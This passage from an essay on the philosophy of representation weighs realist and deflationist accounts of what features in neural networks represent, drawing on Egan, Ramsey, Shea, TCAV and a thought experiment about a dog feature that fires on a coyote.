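Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question Egan's combination of realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. Their worry has some force for networks, since researchers often find a direction by searching for one that correlates with a category, so their choice of category affects which vehicle they find. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if content is just convenient labelling, the main reason for positing representations disappears, and we might as well conclude that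 some cognition has no content.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives a realist reply on Egan's own terms. Egan holds that content explains something only if it meets two conditions. Scientists must tell states apart partly by their content, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. A natural relation must also determine the content, independently of anyone's purposes. Egan thinks content meets neither condition. A brain state that correlates with faces may also correlate with two dots above a curved line, and Egan thinks researchers write "face" because faces are what interest their readers.

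Heemskerk argues that content meets both conditions in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. What the system can discriminate and decode limits the content, regardless of how researchers would like to describe it. Similarly, if a network's later layers can decode a dog's breed from a group of units, "roughly dog-shaped outline" is too coarse a content for the group, but "dog-like appearance, in enough detail to show the breed" is still possible. Decoding seems better for determining how fine-grained a content is than whether it concerns animals or images.

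### An airplane or a shiny tube

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that saying a network trained to label scenes has learned "airplane" requires human interpretation. Where we see a plane, the network might be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly argued that the occasions on which people use a word don't settle what it refers to.

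Räz adds what philosophers of science call the "bad lot" problem. Some methods compare a unit with a fixed list of concepts and report the best match, which will be wrong if the right concept isn't on the list. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), researchers instead supply their own examples of a concept, along with random counterexamples. They train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent the concept. They can then measure how strongly that direction is associated with a class such as "hangar". But the examples still don't determine which concept the direction represents, because a set of airplane pictures is also a set of pictures of shiny tubes.

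This is a weaker conclusion than Egan's. It takes training to read an X-ray, but the fracture is there whether or not anyone sees it. Likewise, people may have to interpret a unit to find out what it represents, but their interpretation needn't be what makes it represent that. Räz thinks existing methods give evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, and that combining the methods and using synthetic data would make them more reliable. For example, researchers could generate images of matt airplanes and of shiny tubes that aren't airplanes.

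### The case for full representations

The neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* that both brains and artificial networks meet Ramsey's challenge. He agrees that reliable causation isn't enough for representation. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar the way brains represent things.

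On this argument, networks differ because their internal structure matches the structure of the world. Poldrack gives the example of a greyscale photograph of a cat in a hat. A system can't learn the right response to each possible image of that size separately, because there are far too many. It can succeed only if it has some structure that suits the images the world actually produces, such as treating a cat as the same cat when the cat moves three pixels down.

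The argument is convincing about structure but less so about content. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, which suits a world where objects can appear anywhere, but it would be strange to say the filters represent that fact. Ramsey calls this "tacit" representation and rejects the idea because it confuses representing something with having an architecture disposed to behave in a certain way. Egan could accept everything Poldrack says about structure and put it in the ecological component.

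Poldrack also appeals to "decouplability", a state's ability to do its job when the thing it represents is absent. When researchers stimulated particular cells in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it saw something that wasn't there. Amplifying a network's feature can have a similar effect. But such effects aren't enough to show representation, because short-circuiting a doorbell also makes it ring with nobody at the door, and we don't conclude that the wire represents visitors.

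Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for states that direct behaviour rather than describe the world. Such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A unit that only raises the score of one word would not meet this condition, but a feature that led a model to avoid a topic by refusing, changing the subject or asking a question might.

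In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat a feature that unites diverse manifestations of a thing as a basic form of conceptual understanding. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which also responds to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF".

According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it predict text. They compare this with the philosopher John Dewey's view that we test ideas by the consequences of acting on them. They claim only that features are functionally analogous to human concepts, and they think language models understand things radically differently from us. Ramsey could answer that a relay with many inputs is still a relay. But uniting inputs matters for explanation if many later processes depend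 on the result, because whatever those processes have learned about the bridge then applies to every form in which it appears in the input.

### How representation could begin

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) asks how a system with no representations could acquire its first one. It examines five frameworks, including teleosemantics and the theory that thought is computation over mental symbols, and argues that each assumes part of what it has to explain. Teleosemantics, for example, derives a state's content from how downstream processes used that state in the past. But if those processes already used the state as a representation, we still have to explain how that use began. The paper compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

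According to the paper, Egan's view also faces this problem, because even if content is a gloss, we still have to say what makes a system eligible for one.

Neural networks are a good test of this argument because researchers can save the weights at every stage of training. The weights start out random, with no dog unit, and one develops later. Researchers can describe each step using the calculus of gradient descent, without referring to content. Shea's conditions for a function, such as feedback that helps explain why a system produces an outcome, don't refer to content either. A defender of Shea can therefore say that representation begins when a system meets such conditions.

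The paper replies that physical facts alone don't explain why a state counts as a representation. This seems to ask too much, because once we know that an organ pumps blood and that natural selection favoured it for doing so, we don't need a further fact to explain why it counts as a heart. Still, the argument is a useful warning against phrases such as "later layers read the unit as a sign of dogs", which add representational content to the description of the mechanism.

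The paper also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. A classifier with fixed weights probably doesn't meet this condition. The paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models performed worse when familiar word patterns no longer matched the logic of a task. Those results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

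### One coyote, five answers

We can test the two sides on a case where the dog feature responds to the wrong animal. Suppose a model that answers questions about photographs has a dog feature, and a photograph of a coyote strongly activates it. The model outputs that the animal is a dog, that it barks, that it probably has an owner, that it should be on a lead and that it will fetch a ball.

The realist's explanation is that the model represents the animal as a dog, and each answer would be sensible if it were one. If this is right, we can also predict the model's answers to new questions. Asked what to feed the animal, it should suggest dog food. Changing the one feature should also change all of the answers together. If each of the five answers failed independently on 10% of coyote photographs, all five would fail together on only one photograph in 100,000. If they all depend on the same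 feature, they could fail together on nearly one in ten.

Someone with the network's weights and a photograph's pixels can calculate the network's answer exactly, so a purely causal description is enough to predict the answer for any given photograph. But the calculation doesn't show why the answers fit together. Shea makes this point about brains, arguing that even when we can identify the neural causes of some behaviour, we don't understand why they produce it unless we connect them with things in the environment.

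The deflationist can make that connection too. Dogs normally activate the feature, and the later layers adjusted to this during training, so they now produce answers that suit dogs whenever it is active. This account also predicts the dog food. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* holds that a state's causal role as a variable in an abstract model sometimes captures its content well, which suggests a way to make the account precise. We could call the variable $D$ and say that dogs, and occasionally coyotes, switch it on, and that it affects all five answers. We seem able to make every prediction in this example without using the word "represents".

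The deflationist's account is a weaker objection to realism than it seems, because on Shea's theory having content consists in the very facts the account cites, about correlation, function and success. The account may therefore describe the content rather than eliminate it. Describing the feature only as a relay from dogs to the next step is worse than either the realist's or the deflationist's account, because it omits the history that explains why the answers suit dogs. If Ramsey added that history, his remaining objection would mostly be to the word "representation".

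The two sides still disagree about whether these facts determine a single content. The feature's response to the coyote is wrong if the feature means "dog", but right if it means "animal that looks like a dog", in which case the error is in the later layers. Both readings lead us to expect the same five answers. If training worked against the feature's response to coyotes, the realist can cite that as a reason to prefer "dog". If training included no look-alikes, its history leaves the question open, and Egan's view that the choice depends on our purposes seems better. So the realist could be right about some features and the deflationist about others.

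### What to write on the label

Ramsey would tell a researcher who labels features to record what the feature does, such as "responds to dogs, makes 'lead' more likely", and to keep "represents" for parts of a model that the network uses. Egan would allow the label "dog" but would keep it separate from the theory itself, which describes the computation and what normally goes with it. Someone with a different purpose could choose a different label. A realist would treat "dog" as a hypothesis that might be false even if it predicts the feature's activation well. The researcher should therefore also look at the training data and check whether the feature's errors lead to the kinds of answers that would suit a dog.

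In practice, a realist and Egan would run many of the same experiments. To choose between the labels "this is a test" and "this text looks like a test", the realist would look at how the model was trained, while Egan would ask what the auditor wants to explain. Either way, the auditor should check whether the feature activates on realistic tests.
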